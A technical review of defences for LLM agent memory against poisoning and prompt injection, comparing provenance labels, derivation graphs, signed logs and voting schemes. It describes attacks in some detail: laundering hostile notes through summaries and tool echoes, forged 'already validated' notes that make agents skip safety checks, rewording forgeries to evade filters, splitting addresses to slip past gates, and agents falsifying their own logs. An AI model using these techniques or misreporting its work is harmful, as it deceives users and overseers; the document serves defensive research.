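Before a sensitive action, a gate picks out the value that matters most for security, such as the recipient of an email. Call this value *v*. The gate then works through these steps:

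1. Collect the retrieved untrusted memories that "push" *v*.
2. If there are none, allow the action.
3. If at least two independent trusted sources confirm *v*, allow it.
4. If the user has approved this exact action, allow it and use up the approval.
5. Otherwise, refuse.

When the user asks about backups, the agent retrieves the note and tries to send the customer list to the outside address. The gate blocks the transfer unless the user approves it, because the address comes from an untrusted note and no trusted source confirms the address.

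All of this depends on the monitor identifying each channel correctly. Louck suggests authenticating tools with certificates or signed responses, so that the monitor can't mistake a web page for the bank because of what is written on the page.

### Three ways to launder an item

Louck calls a defence malleable if an attacker can raise an item's label without real consent from the user or a trusted source. Let D(*x*) be the label that a defence gives to item *x*, and let τ be any series of changes the attacker can bring about:

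D is malleable if D(τ(*x*)) > D(*x*) for some *x* and τ

The attacker can cause three kinds of change. In self-summary, the agent rewrites hostile text as its own note, as in the backup example. In an echo by a trusted tool, a tool that the system trusts, such as a company's translation service, takes in the attacker's text and returns it as its own output. In faked agreement, the attacker plants the same false address in several places so that it seems well confirmed.

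In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-3B write memories from AgentDojo material without tracking sources. In 99.0% of the hostile cases, the memory presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or a confirmation. Only 8.3% of the cases led to the attacker's action, so a memory store can be full of mislabelled memories even when few attacks succeed.

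TMA-NM's inheritance rule covers summaries and echoes. Faked agreement fails because untrusted items never count as confirmation, however many there are.

But the rule for echoes works only when the monitor sees hostile text going into a tool. If the user searches a mailbox for "backup", the search term is trusted, and the stranger's email appears only in the result. The email then counts as trusted if the developer has put the search tool on the approved list. The list should therefore include only tools whose output can't contain text written by outsiders, or the program should label each field of the output separately, as FIDES does.

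### What "non-malleable" means

The term "malleable" comes from cryptography, where it describes an encryption scheme that lets an outsider turn the encrypted form of one number into the encrypted form of a related number. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) defines a property similar to nonmalleability for programs that label data for both secrecy and trust.

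They illustrate it with a sealed-bid auction. Alice sends her bid to an auctioneer. Bob can't read it, but the program lets him submit "Alice's bid plus 1" as his own, and the auctioneer endorses the result. Bob always wins at the lowest possible price without learning what Alice offered.

Cecchetti and colleagues prevent this with a rule called transparent endorsement. A program may raise its trust in a value only if whoever supplied the value could have read the information in it. A companion rule for releasing secrets, robust declassification, requires that an attacker who interferes with the program learn no more than one who only watches.

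The original definition of the combined property was complicated and depended on events inside the program. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* (Kanniwadi and Myers, 2026) gives a simpler definition, in which a program is secure if an attacker who can alter data using secrets they can't read has no advantage over an attacker who can't do this.

Louck describes TMA-NM as a direct instantiation of this property, which is too strong. Transparent endorsement depends on who may read the data, and TMA-NM's labels record only trust:

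untrusted < agent < trusted

Suppose an agent runs the auction and Bob emails it that his bid is one dollar more than Alice's. The agent looks up Alice's sealed bid, works out that Bob is offering $501, and asks its user to approve recording that bid. TMA-NM correctly labels the figure untrusted but accepts the user's approval. Transparent endorsement would forbid the approval, because Bob could not have known the figure.

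In practice, TMA-NM enforces something closer to Biba's low-water mark with strict conditions on endorsement. This still helps protect memory, but it doesn't give the guarantees that Cecchetti and colleagues proved.

### The three theorems

Louck modelled saving, retrieving and acting in TLA+, a language for describing a system as states and steps. The program TLC then explored every state the model could reach. The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions, and a threshold of two confirmations. A state is unsafe if an untrusted item has caused a sensitive action without enough confirmations or the user's approval.

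The theorems concern this small model:

- **Insufficiency:** any gate that judges an item by its content, or by a derivation link that depends on the content, is malleable and can reach an unsafe state. TLC's example is to save an untrusted item, paraphrase it and act on it.
- **Necessity:** if the monitor doesn't fix origin labels when it saves items, the system can reach an unsafe state.
- **Sufficiency:** with those labels and the rules for confirmation and approval, none of the 3,270 reachable states is unsafe.

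To extend the sufficiency result, Louck used an inductive invariant, a set of conditions that every step preserves. The model checker TLC started from every state that met the conditions, including states the system could never reach, and found no step that broke them. If the conditions hold at the start, they hold after any number of steps. The machine check covered only the small model. Louck argues by hand that the number of slots and sessions makes no difference, and leaves a full machine-checked proof for later.

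The insufficiency theorem is false as stated, for the same reason as Sharma's theorem about filters. A gate that refuses everything is a counterexample, since rewriting an item can't raise the label the gate gives it. TLC also couldn't have checked "any gate", since it explores only the gates written into the model. Because of the same counterexample, the necessity theorem shows only that TMA-NM needs its labels, not that every safe system does.

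The sufficiency theorem holds partly because of how the model is defined. The model allows an action only when the safety property holds, so an unsafe action can't happen. The model also supplies two facts that a real monitor would have to discover. The first is each item's origin, which stays attached when the text is paraphrased, so the monitor never has to work out where a new summary came from. The second is which memory slot caused each action.

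*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* proves a sounder result about gates that see only text. A filter can't tell an honest entry from a false one with the same words, and this result covers imperfect imitations as well. Consider a record, such as a landlord's notice, that either a legitimate source or an attacker wrote. Let *p*_L be the probability that the gate accepts the account number in the genuine record, and *p*_A the probability that it accepts the one in the forgery. Then:

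*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of the gate's input in the two cases. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if genuine and forged records are always distinguishable. A gate that refuses everything satisfies the formula, because both probabilities are zero.

In experiments from the same paper, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 summarized conversations in which an attacker had planted an account number. When the attacker wrote an instruction, 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the number marked it as suspicious, but most summaries left it unmarked when the attacker wrote it as plain data.

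The researchers then tested Progent, a system that uses the user's request to decide which actions to permit. The user had given the landlord's real account number, but a forged notice gave the attacker's. Progent permitted payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases when it worked from the summary, but never when it worked from the user's own words.

### The benchmark on eight models

Louck tested TMA-NM with eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all of which now have successors. The agents handled payments, purchases, changes of settings and transfers of data. These are the attack success rates, with the laundering column averaging the three channels:

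| Defence | Direct attack | Laundering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Scoring the content | 0% | 68% |
| Derivation graph | 0% | 47% |
| Labels that assume memory is clean | 84% | 68% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

Every defence allowed all the legitimate actions that trusted sources had confirmed. TMA-NM stopped all 192 attempts on each laundering channel, so the 95% interval for the attack success rate on each channel runs from 0% to 2.0%.

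Apart from the zeros, these percentages mostly measure the models. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 74% of the time through summaries, 68% through echoes and 61% through faked agreement. The derivation-graph baseline follows a fixed rule that stops faked agreement but does nothing about summaries or echoes. Its average is therefore what one would expect from the undefended rates:

(74% + 68% + 0%) / 3 ≈ 47%

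So the 47% doesn't estimate how often a derivation graph loses track of a paraphrase. TMA-NM's zero also follows from its rule, if the labels are correct.

In a further test of content scoring, a model rated each memory from 0 to 100 for how malicious it seemed, and Louck varied the score at which the program blocked it. At a threshold of 5, only 3.7% of laundering attacks succeeded, but the program also blocked two-thirds of legitimate actions. At 75, it allowed every legitimate action and 25.9% of attacks. The only threshold that stopped every attack also blocked every legitimate action. This agrees with the bound on text-only gates, since a laundered memory reads like a harmless one.

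Louck also ran TMA-NM on top of Mem0, which rewrites what it stores. Across six models, attacks succeeded in 50.0% of 96 trials without a defence and in none with TMA-NM. The agents carried out 95 of 96 legitimate actions in both conditions. The labels survived the rewriting because the monitor keeps them in its own record, outside Mem0. But the test used only two attack scenarios, too few to show what would happen to the labels in a store that keeps merging notes from many sources. In such a store, the monitor would need to know which notes went into each merged note.

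In another test, the agents looked up information and acted over several turns. Attacks succeeded in 61.7% of the undefended episodes and in none of the 128 episodes with TMA-NM.

### Would MemLineage have failed?

Louck built both TMA-NM and the baselines, including a derivation-graph baseline meant to represent *MemLineage*. Louck writes that this baseline gets "perfect" links between items. But the attack assumes that summarizing removes the link, and the baseline then treats the unlinked note as trusted.

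The simplest mode of *MemLineage* keeps each new note tied to its original source by counting every retrieved memory as a full parent of the note. In the paper's scripted two-session test, the agent's summary of a hostile vendor document kept the "external" label and the document as its parent. The gate then blocked the email, and would have done so whatever the document's wording.

The baseline does imitate a real weakness in other configurations, which can lose track of a hostile parent if a judge underrates it or the program never records it. But their failure doesn't mean that every derivation graph fails.

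In other tests, the baseline is even less like the original. In a separate set of trials, it allowed 24.4% of blatant attacks even though it had correctly identified the memory's source. When Louck recreated the Trojan Hippo attack, the baseline allowed 78% of attempts, the same share as with no defence, because the attacker's address didn't conflict with anything in a trusted register. Even without such a conflict, the gate in *MemLineage* can refuse a sensitive action because the memory behind the address came from outside.

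Louck tried changing the baseline's default, using three models. In the table, the two middle columns give attack success rates, and the last two give the share of legitimate actions that the program allowed.

| Rule for notes with no clear source | Summary attacks | Echo attacks | Legitimate actions, clear source | Legitimate actions, unclear source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph: trust them | 78% | 74% | 100% | 100% |
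| Graph: distrust them | 0% | 74% | 100% | 0% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Changing this one setting stopped every attack through a summary, but it also blocked every legitimate action whose source was unclear.

TMA-NM avoids this problem because it has more information. In the main benchmark, its monitor assigns every item its true origin. If some of its records were missing, the monitor would also have to choose between trusting the affected items and refusing to act on them. A fairer test would give both systems the same records, with the same gaps.

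Echo attacks still worked 74% of the time after the change because the baseline treats anything a trusted tool returns as trusted. *MemLineage* classes the output of audited tools as only semi-trusted, since an attacker may have influenced what the tools read. It doesn't explicitly state TMA-NM's rule that a tool's output inherits the labels of its inputs, but a derivation graph could apply that rule by recording the inputs as parents of the output.

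Louck anticipates this reply and argues that a graph whose labels follow origin in this way would be an instance of TMA-NM. This makes the claim true by definition, because any graph that resisted laundering would no longer count as a derivation graph.

### Which memory pushed the address?

The weakest part of TMA-NM is the first step of its gate, which collects the untrusted memories that support a value. The backup note's label doesn't depend on the note's wording, but the program still has to connect the note to the address in the email. The obvious way is to search the note for the address, but that is the content matching TMA-NM was supposed to avoid.

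Louck lists this as a limitation of the paper. When the program can't see inside the model, "attributing which retrieved value the agent actually used requires value-level taint propagation". Louck writes that the main benchmark doesn't depend on text matching. But a larger study, in which TMA-NM stopped all 4,032 attacks, used text matching as a stand-in for this tracking, and Louck concedes that an attacker could evade it by disguising the text. The best-informed attackers in that study forged approvals such as "Finance-verified", which TMA-NM ignores, instead of disguising text.

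Suppose a hostile page gives the first half of an email address and another page gives the second half. The agent joins them and tries to send the customer list there. If the gate searches for the complete address, it won't find it in any untrusted memory, so step 2 allows the email. Louck acknowledges the same gap for values the model assembles from fragments in its context.

TMA-NM therefore allows an action if the program finds no untrusted source, which is a version of the default that Louck criticizes in *MemLineage*. Louck also describes the gate as allowing only values that come from trusted sources or have enough confirmation. That stricter gate would refuse the assembled address, but the published steps don't implement it.

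Xu and colleagues built a similar system, PPMF, with a safer default. Both systems give a claim no more authority than its least trusted source, and both have to connect memories to the arguments of a tool call. PPMF first looks for an explicit reference to a memory. If there is none, it compares web addresses, account numbers and other identifiers with those recorded alongside each memory, and if several memories match, it uses the least trusted one. It allows payments, emails and deletions only when they are supported by a record that the user confirmed for the same target. A disguised address would match no such record, so PPMF would block the action.

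This default can block legitimate actions when provenance is missing. When Xu and colleagues removed the provenance from 20% of records, no attack succeeded, but the share of legitimate actions that went through fell to 81.4%. PPMF also depends on the records being genuine. With 10% of confirmations forged, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

Louck proposes attaching an unforgeable token to each value to record its authority, and keeping the token with the value as it moves through the system. CaMeL and FIDES do something similar with labels. Like those labels, the tokens would be lost once the model read a value, such as an address, and wrote it out again.

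The developer could keep untrusted values out of the planning model's context, as FIDES is designed to do. Or the program could block sensitive actions in any session that retrieved an untrusted note, much like the rule Das and colleagues tested. Blocking them would stop the assembled address, but it would also stop many harmless actions. With either change, TMA-NM would closely resemble FIDES with labels that last between sessions.

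### Reading only the user's words

*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* describes a way to avoid some of this tracing. The program computes a MAC for each of the user's messages when it arrives and keeps the exact text each time it summarizes the conversation. The agent reads the summary, while the program that decides what to permit reads only the user's original messages. A hostile document can change the summary but not the permissions derived from those messages. In 40 attacked AgentDojo episodes, no attack succeeded while the agent was reading a summary.

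Tying authority to the original source works best when the user has stated the important value. If the user says "pay the account on the landlord's notice", the user hasn't given the account number, and the program has to decide whether to trust the notice.

The paper also points out a weakness in relying on origin alone. If an attacker replays an old message from the user, its origin is still "the user". The same is true of every message in a list that omits the user's latest one, such as a cancellation. Louck's approvals can't be reused because each works only once, but an origin label doesn't show whether an instruction is still current. The program in the compaction paper therefore also checks the order and number of messages. In tests on 76 transcripts without the number check, it accepted a list missing the latest message every time.

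### Two kinds of design or two default settings?

The evidence supports distinguishing between judging a memory by its text and recording where it came from. Even with better models, an attacker who can write a convincing imitation of a legitimate memory will get past any gate that checks only the text and is permissive enough to be useful.

The evidence doesn't show that origin labels and derivation graphs are different kinds of design. TMA-NM can give a summary the label of its least trusted source only if it has a record of the sources, and that record is a derivation graph. If the monitor counts everything the agent retrieved as a source, it works like the simplest mode of *MemLineage* and will also taint many harmless notes. If it is more selective, it has to estimate which retrieved items influenced the summary, and an attacker can try to distort that estimate.

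Apart from TMA-NM's rule on independent confirmation, the remaining differences between the two systems are mostly settings. One is whether a tool's output inherits the labels of its inputs, and TMA-NM has the clearer rule on this. Another is what the program does when it can't find a source, and the published default in both systems is to allow the action. For a developer who wants to stop the backup note, that setting probably matters more than which system they choose.

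## What if a permitted writer is compromised or wrong?

TMA-NM's origin labels limit the effects of a stranger's text, but a note from the user or a trusted tool keeps its full authority even if it is false. An attacker who takes over a plugin with permission to write to memory can use it to save false information with a valid signature and a trusted label. A plugin that hasn't been compromised can also save false information this way by mistake.

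*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that checking signatures can't protect against a permitted writer that is compromised or wrong. As with content filters, a program given only a signed statement receives the same input whether the statement is true or false, so it must return the same result.

Software publishers faced this problem in May 2026. Attackers got their own code into the release process of TanStack, a popular set of JavaScript libraries, and took a login token from the memory of the machine running that process. According to SLSA (2026), a project that writes security standards for software releases, the attackers then published 84 malicious packages under TanStack's name. The packages had valid provenance records that named the right project and release process.

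A developer who can't rule out a compromised writer could check what happened instead of trusting the note, limit how much any one note can affect an answer, or ask for confirmation from a second source. Each option depends on an assumption that an attacker may be able to break.

### Forged records of finished work

Agents often save notes about their own work to avoid repeating it. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called FARMA that exploits these notes. In the main example, an agent must validate patient records before importing them into a hospital database. An attacker who controls a plugin with write access saves three notes, in the agent's usual style, recording that another system has already validated the source of the records. None of these notes contains an instruction. The attacker then adds ten more,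 each citing the earlier ones as precedent. When a real import request arrives, the agent retrieves the notes and skips the validation.

The extra notes also defeat defences that discard memories which disagree with the majority, because the forged notes become the majority. One such defence, A-MemGuard, stopped none of the attacks on the hospital agent.

Karamchandani and colleagues ran 50 trials in each setting and counted an attack only if the agent had behaved safely with an empty memory. FARMA succeeded in every trial on the hospital agent, whether it ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini or Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-4o mini, it succeeded in 52% of trials on a question-answering agent and 48% on a shopping agent. Besides the notes, those two agents had search results or product listings as evidence when deciding.

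Their defence, SENTINEL, relies almost entirely on a wording filter, which gives each note five scores between 0 and 1 and combines them:

total = 0.2 × (outside source + false count + stock phrases + perfect record + standard opening)

SENTINEL gives a decision log higher scores if the note comes from an outside source, cites more earlier runs than the memory store contains, uses many phrases such as "established pattern", reports perfect results over many runs, or opens like a typical log entry. It rejects any note whose total exceeds 0.5. This reduced the attack success rate to 0% on the hospital and shopping agents and 6% on the question-answering agent, and SENTINEL rejected none of 326 genuine notes.

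The published rules don't fully explain these results. The paper's sample note for the first stage of the attack lists the agent's own name as its source and mentions no earlier runs, so it can score only for stock phrases and openings. Its total can't exceed 0.4, yet the paper reports that the filter rejects it.

Rewording the forgeries is a bigger problem. In a preliminary test, Karamchandani and colleagues found that the filter gave little protection against an attacker who knew its patterns. Rahman and Kim (2026) automated this attacker in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*. They gave a language model the filter's list of signals and had it rewrite the forgeries. After each attempt, they told the model whether the filter had caught the note or the agent had ignored it. Its first note succeeded against both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

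They also tested a fixed set of reworded notes against their own versions of several defences. These are the attack success rates:

| Defence | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99% | 44% |
| SENTINEL's wording filter | 99% | 99% | 43% |
| Filter for unusual entries | 85% | 85% | 43% |
| Signatures | 99% | 99% | 44% |
| Proof-of-Execution Memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

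Signing made no difference because the attacker was a permitted writer, so the forged notes had valid signatures. The filter for unusual entries did little because the forged notes looked about as ordinary as genuine ones.

Three models are too few to support Rahman and Kim's conclusion that the attack becomes more effective as models improve, and all three now have much better successors. Rahman and Kim reason that stronger models are better at picking up a hint that a check is already done. But in the automated attack, 77% of the notes fooled GPT-4o and 100% fooled the weaker GPT-4o mini, the opposite of the trend they describe, although each search stopped after ten successes.

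### Checking the event instead of the note

Proof-of-Execution Memory, or PoEM, ignores the wording of notes. Whenever a safety step runs, the trusted program that carries out the agent's actions adds an entry to a separate log. It uses a secret key that plugins don't have:

code of new entry = HMAC_K(action ‖ subject ‖ step number ‖ code of previous entry)

Suppose the agent tries to skip validation for records from a clinic. The program checks that the log's chain of codes is intact and looks for an entry showing that the clinic's records were validated. If it finds one, the agent may skip the step. Otherwise, the program runs the validation. A forged note can change what the agent tries to do, but it can't add an entry to the log.

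PoEM stopped all 300 reworded attacks on each of the three models, and all 180 with the original wording. This follows from the design, because the log had no entry for the forged check, so the program always ran the real one. PoEM also raised no false alarms in any of the nine combinations of model and task, since it allows any skip that has a matching log entry. SENTINEL rejected a third of the genuine notes in the same comparison, but one of the three styles of note was an audit log worded much like a forgery, so that figure mostly reflects which notes Rahman and Kim chose.

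A false alarm here only makes the agent repeat a check. A rule that repeats every check, whatever the memory contains, also stopped every attack. Rahman and Kim call that rule "entirely useless" because the agent can never skip anything, but the agent could still finish its tasks. PoEM's advantage over that rule is that it saves work, which matters most when a check is slow or interrupts the user.

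They also attacked PoEM directly by forging a log entry without the key, relying on a genuine check of a different source, and planting a note that the source was exempt from checks. PoEM blocked all three attacks, but the first two succeeded against a simpler version that verified neither the chain nor the subject.

A published log entry shows that a check ran, but not its result. If the program also logs failed checks, an attacker could submit bad records, let them fail, and then plant a note saying the check is done. The log entry would then seem to justify skipping the check. Past checks also never expire, even if the clinic's records have changed since, so Rahman and Kim recommend expiry dates or fresh checks. Logging each result with a hash of the records it covered would fix both problems.

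Taken literally, the formula also lacks a separator, as Sharma's signing formula does, so an intruder who can edit the log could turn one entry into another.

PoEM protects only the decisions that the developer connects to it. If a forged note leads the agent to send patient records to the wrong clinic, and no required step guards that action, PoEM won't prevent it. It also fails if the attacker gets the key or can make the trusted program log a step.

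*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) applies a similar check to what the agent reports about its tools. The program signs a receipt for each tool call, which records details such as the number of results. If the agent reports five results and the receipt shows three, the program detects the mismatch. A receipt doesn't show whether the tool's output was true.

### Who writes the log?

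PoEM depends on the program that runs the agent recording events accurately. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested what happens when it doesn't. They made the coding agent aider falsify its log as it worked, leaving out the model's reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in 14 others. The log's hash chain passed verification in all 28. A separate process kept a second log, which recorded the messages to and from the model and which processes ran. Comparing the two logs exposed all 28 falsifications.

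Some programs leave events out of their records even when no one attacks them. SWE-agent, an unmodified coding agent, saved incomplete records in 19 of 28 runs because it rejected some of the model's replies and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

Using comparison rules fixed in advance, checks against the second log caught 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones. In a harder trial, the program changed a failed software test to a pass before the model saw it, so the log of messages contained the same false result. The log of processes still held the test's real exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. PoEM could use the same method by having the operating system record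 whether the validation ran and how it ended.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that even a signed, tamper-evident log can't reveal an event it never recorded. For PoEM, a missing entry only causes an unnecessary check. A missing entry is much more serious if a company uses the log to prove that its agent never exported the customer list.

*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request sign a receipt for it, so that the evidence doesn't depend on whoever runs the agent. A dishonest service could still issue a false receipt, so the paper also proposes checking for matching receipts from the other services involved. An agent that avoids all of these services leaves no receipts.

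### When memory gets permissions wrong

Going back to the original events also helps with honest mistakes. Cerruti and colleagues, who found that repeated rewriting creates false permissions, tried keeping only permission records whose sources all had authority to grant them. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but so did the share of legitimate actions that went through, from 93.1% to 53.2%. The filter deleted valid permissions that also cited a colleague without that authority, and kept some that came from the right person but had the wrong limits or were no longer in force.

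Rebuilding the memory from the full history every three updates worked better, reducing unauthorised actions from 27.7% to 4.3% on average across the three business settings without reducing legitimate ones. But new errors can appear soon after a rebuild. In one small purchasing test, the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages, and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild. A developer could therefore check the original permissions just before each sensitive action, if the program has kept them.

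### Limiting the influence of one entry

An event log can show that a check ran, but not what a company's approval limit should be. For facts that a log can't confirm, Sharma's SMSR adds a second defence to its signatures. The program retrieves the 20 most relevant entries with valid signatures and has the model answer five times, each time from five of those entries picked at random. A judge model labels each answer "correct", "malicious" or "neither", and the program returns an answer with the most common label.

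Suppose one of the 20 entries is hostile. The chance that a sample misses it is the number of ways to choose five of the 19 genuine entries, divided by the number of ways to choose five of all 20:

11,628 / 15,504 = 75%

Each sample therefore has a 25% chance of containing the hostile entry. To win a majority, the entry must be in at least three of the five samples:

10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.088 + 0.015 + 0.001 ≈ 10.4%

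This bound assumes the worst case, in which the model repeats the lie whenever it sees it. In 450 trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time, with a 95% interval of 5.8% to 10.9%. The rate was the same with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A small store gives much weaker protection. With only ten genuine entries and one hostile one, a sample misses the hostile entry just 55% of the time. More hostile entries weaken the bound further:

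| Candidates | Hostile entries | Clean samples | Bound on attack success | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 75% | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| 20 | 2 | 55% | 40.2% | Not tested |
| 20 | 3 | 40% | 68.4% | Not tested |
| 11 | 1 | 55% | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| 12 | 2 | 32% | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| 13 | 3 | 20% | 94.5% | 92.7% |

To lower the bound to 10%, the program needs 39 candidates if two entries are hostile and 57 if three are. FARMA writes 13 forged notes. If all of them were among 20 candidates, only about 0.1% of samples would be clean. Sharma suggests limiting how many entries each user can write and rejecting near-duplicates, though an attacker might avoid the duplicate check by varying the wording.

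Random sampling also makes true entries less likely to be used. If only one of the 20 candidates contains the current approval limit, that entry appears in three or more samples only about 10% of the time. A larger pool therefore protects better against a lone false entry by reducing the influence of any one entry, including a true one.

The voting procedure needs changes before deployment. A judge can reliably label an answer "malicious" only if it has the right answer, in which case the program doesn't need a vote. The published procedure would also return an answer labelled "malicious" if that label won the vote. A real system could instead group answers that mean the same thing, without deciding which group is right. Grouping only identically worded answers would not work, because false answers tend to repeat one specific claim while honest answers vary in wording. On one set of 15 questions,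 the attack succeeded 93.3% of the time when the program counted identical answers and 13.3% when it counted the judge's labels.

The program should also require at least three matching answers. If SMSR gets two malicious labels, two correct ones and one "neither", the vote is tied, a case the bound does not cover. If the hostile entry won every vote in which it reached two or more samples, the attack would succeed about 37% of the time.

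### Asking for a second source

SMSR counts entries, so a hijacked plugin gains influence by writing more of them. Louck's TMA-NM instead counts the sources that support a claim. When an untrusted memory supplies the bank account for a payment, TMA-NM's gate allows the payment only if two independent trusted sources confirm the account or the user approves it. Sources are considered independent if they have different keys, separate administrators and no shared upstream data. A company's supplier register and its bank's confirmation service might qualify, but two services from one vendor would not.

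If two sources each have a 1% chance of confirming a false account, and their errors are independent, both will confirm it 0.01% of the time. If both copy their data from the same supplier database, an error there can raise that rate to 1%.

Louck tested this on three models by letting the attacker control some of the trusted sources. These are the attack success rates:

| Compromised sources | Confirmations required | Counting all sources | Counting only independent sources |
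|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Two independent | 2 | 67% | 67% |
| Two with a shared upstream source | 2 | 67% | 0% |
| Two independent | 3 | 0% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the counting rule. The other figures are 67% rather than 100% probably because the models didn't always attempt the attacker's action. The program also had a correct record of which sources shared data, but a real company may not know that its supplier register and its accounting system both import bank details from the same emailed invoice.

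A more serious gap is that the two-source rule applies only when the gate finds an untrusted memory behind the account. A hijacked accounting tool could therefore supply the attacker's account directly, without a second source. The 0% figure for one compromised source covers only cases where the account first arrives in an untrusted memory and the hijacked tool then confirms it. Louck names a fully compromised trusted tool as a remaining risk and offers the two-source rule as the answer, but the gate never applies the rule when the tool supplies the account directly.

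A developer could close this gap by requiring two confirmations for every large payment, regardless of where the account came from. The program would then have to ask the user whenever there was no second source, and Louck leaves open how often routine actions have two sources. The user would still have to notice that the account was wrong.

### False beliefs that only change an answer

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one sends an AI assistant a prompt that also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. Because the user's click sends the prompt, a program that labels text by its channel could label the hidden instruction as the user's, unless it treats text from links separately.

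If the user later asks which accounting software to buy, the assistant can give a biased answer without taking any sensitive action. There is no skipped step for PoEM to check and no payment for TMA-NM to stop. Louck reports that biased answers remained common under every defence tested, including TMA-NM.

SMSR's sampling applies to answers, so it might weaken the effect of a single planted recommendation. But Sharma tested only questions about company policy, each with one correct answer. A question about which software to buy may not have a single correct answer. A user who clicks several of a company's buttons could also save several copies of its recommendation.

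## What do these controls cost in speed, finished tasks and user effort?

Sharma's SMSR makes ten model calls to answer one question, because it answers five times and has a judge rate each answer. Checking the signature on a retrieved memory takes less than a millionth of a second. In other controls too, signatures, hashes and fixed rules add almost no delay, while extra model calls add a lot. But the extra computing is often a smaller problem than the tasks an agent fails to finish under strict rules and the work people have to do to label its tools and approve some of its actions.

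The last column of this table shows the share of attack-free tasks that agents finished, first without each control and then with it. The FIDES figures are averages over AgentDojo's four settings.

| Control | Models and workload | Added computing | Tasks finished, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MemLineage* | Scripted tests with no model | 0.21 ms to save an entry, 0.72 ms to check eight | 4 of 4 → 4 of 4 |
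| Louck's TMA-NM | Eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on payments, purchases and similar actions | 0.0013 ms per decision | 96% → 96% |
| Rahman and Kim's PoEM | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks with a safety check | 1.46 ms per decision with 1,000 logged events | No justified skip refused |
| Sharma's signatures alone | Claude Haiku 4.5, on company policy questions | Under 0.001 ms per entry | 90% → 90% |
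| Sharma's signatures and voting | The same | Ten model calls instead of one | 90% → 85% |
| FIDES | GPT-4o, on AgentDojo | Extra model calls, no timings published | 84% → 50% |
| FIDES | o1, on AgentDojo | The same | 84% → 61% |
| NeuroTaint | Logs of TaintBench scenarios | 0.25 s per unit audited, after the event | Unchanged, since it only reads logs |

The last column can't be used to rank the systems because their tasks are too different. Many AgentDojo tasks require the agent to act on text that strangers could have written, which FIDES restricts. Answering Sharma's questions requires only the company's own policies. The times come from different machines, but hardware differences are too small to explain the gap between a signature check and a model call.

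### Cheap signatures, expensive model calls

In *MemLineage*, creating a signature takes 0.027 ms and checking one takes 0.081 ms. Retrieving eight memories takes 0.72 ms, nearly all of it spent checking their signatures. Rahman and Kim's calls to GPT-4o mini took about 1,218 ms each, roughly 1,700 times as long as that retrieval.

Producing a proof that an entry is in the log may become slow as the log grows. It took 0.016 ms with 16 entries and 0.299 ms with 256, an 18-fold increase that roughly matches the growth in entries. *MemLineage* attributes the increase to the extra levels of the Merkle tree, but the number of levels only doubled. If the time keeps growing in proportion to the number of entries, a proof from a log of a million entries would take more than a second. The program could avoid this by storing the tree's intermediate hashes instead of recomputing them.

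PoEM has a similar problem because it rechecks its whole log before letting an agent skip a safety step. With 1,000 events, the check takes 0.12% as long as a model call, but with 100,000 it takes 150 ms, or about 12%. Rahman and Kim suggest remembering the last verified entry and checking only newer ones. They kept the log in RAM, so a log on disk shared by several programs would be slower.

TMA-NM's gate takes 1.3 microseconds, counting only its final decision, while asking a model whether a memory looks malicious takes about 2 seconds. Louck's proposed fix for disguised addresses, a token that follows each value through the agent's work, would add to the gate's time.

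If SMSR runs its five attempts in parallel, users wait only about twice as long, but the company still pays for ten calls. Sharma puts this at roughly $0.001 per question. That looks too low, since the main experiments cost about $2 for about 3,160 calls, or about $0.006 for ten. Stronger protection requires more calls, which raises the cost. With one hostile entry among 20, the worst-case attack success rate falls from 10.4% with ten calls to 7.1% with 14 and 3.4% with 22.

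FIDES and CaMeL both call a second model when they need to read untrusted text without showing it to the planner. In Costa and colleagues' hotel-booking task, FIDES makes about ten model calls, while an ordinary agent could do the task in three. FIDES needs more because it queries the second model three times and runs the planner after each step. Costa and colleagues have not optimized FIDES for speed, but they suggest putting several questions in one query and running several tools at once.

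NeuroTaint runs after the agent has finished, so it doesn't keep the user waiting, but its warnings come too late to stop an action such as sending an email. Its counterfactual test uses an average of 457 tokens per query.

### How many tasks do agents still finish?

Costa and colleagues write in their introduction that hiding untrusted text reduces the share of finished tasks by only 6.3%. That figure is for o1 with the policy checks switched off, and the loss with GPT-4o is 23.7 percentage points. FIDES still lets some attacks through when the checks are off, so neither figure shows the full loss from securing the agent. With the checks on, the share of finished tasks is 23 percentage points lower than for an ordinary agent with no defence when both use o1, and 34 points lower when both use GPT-4o.

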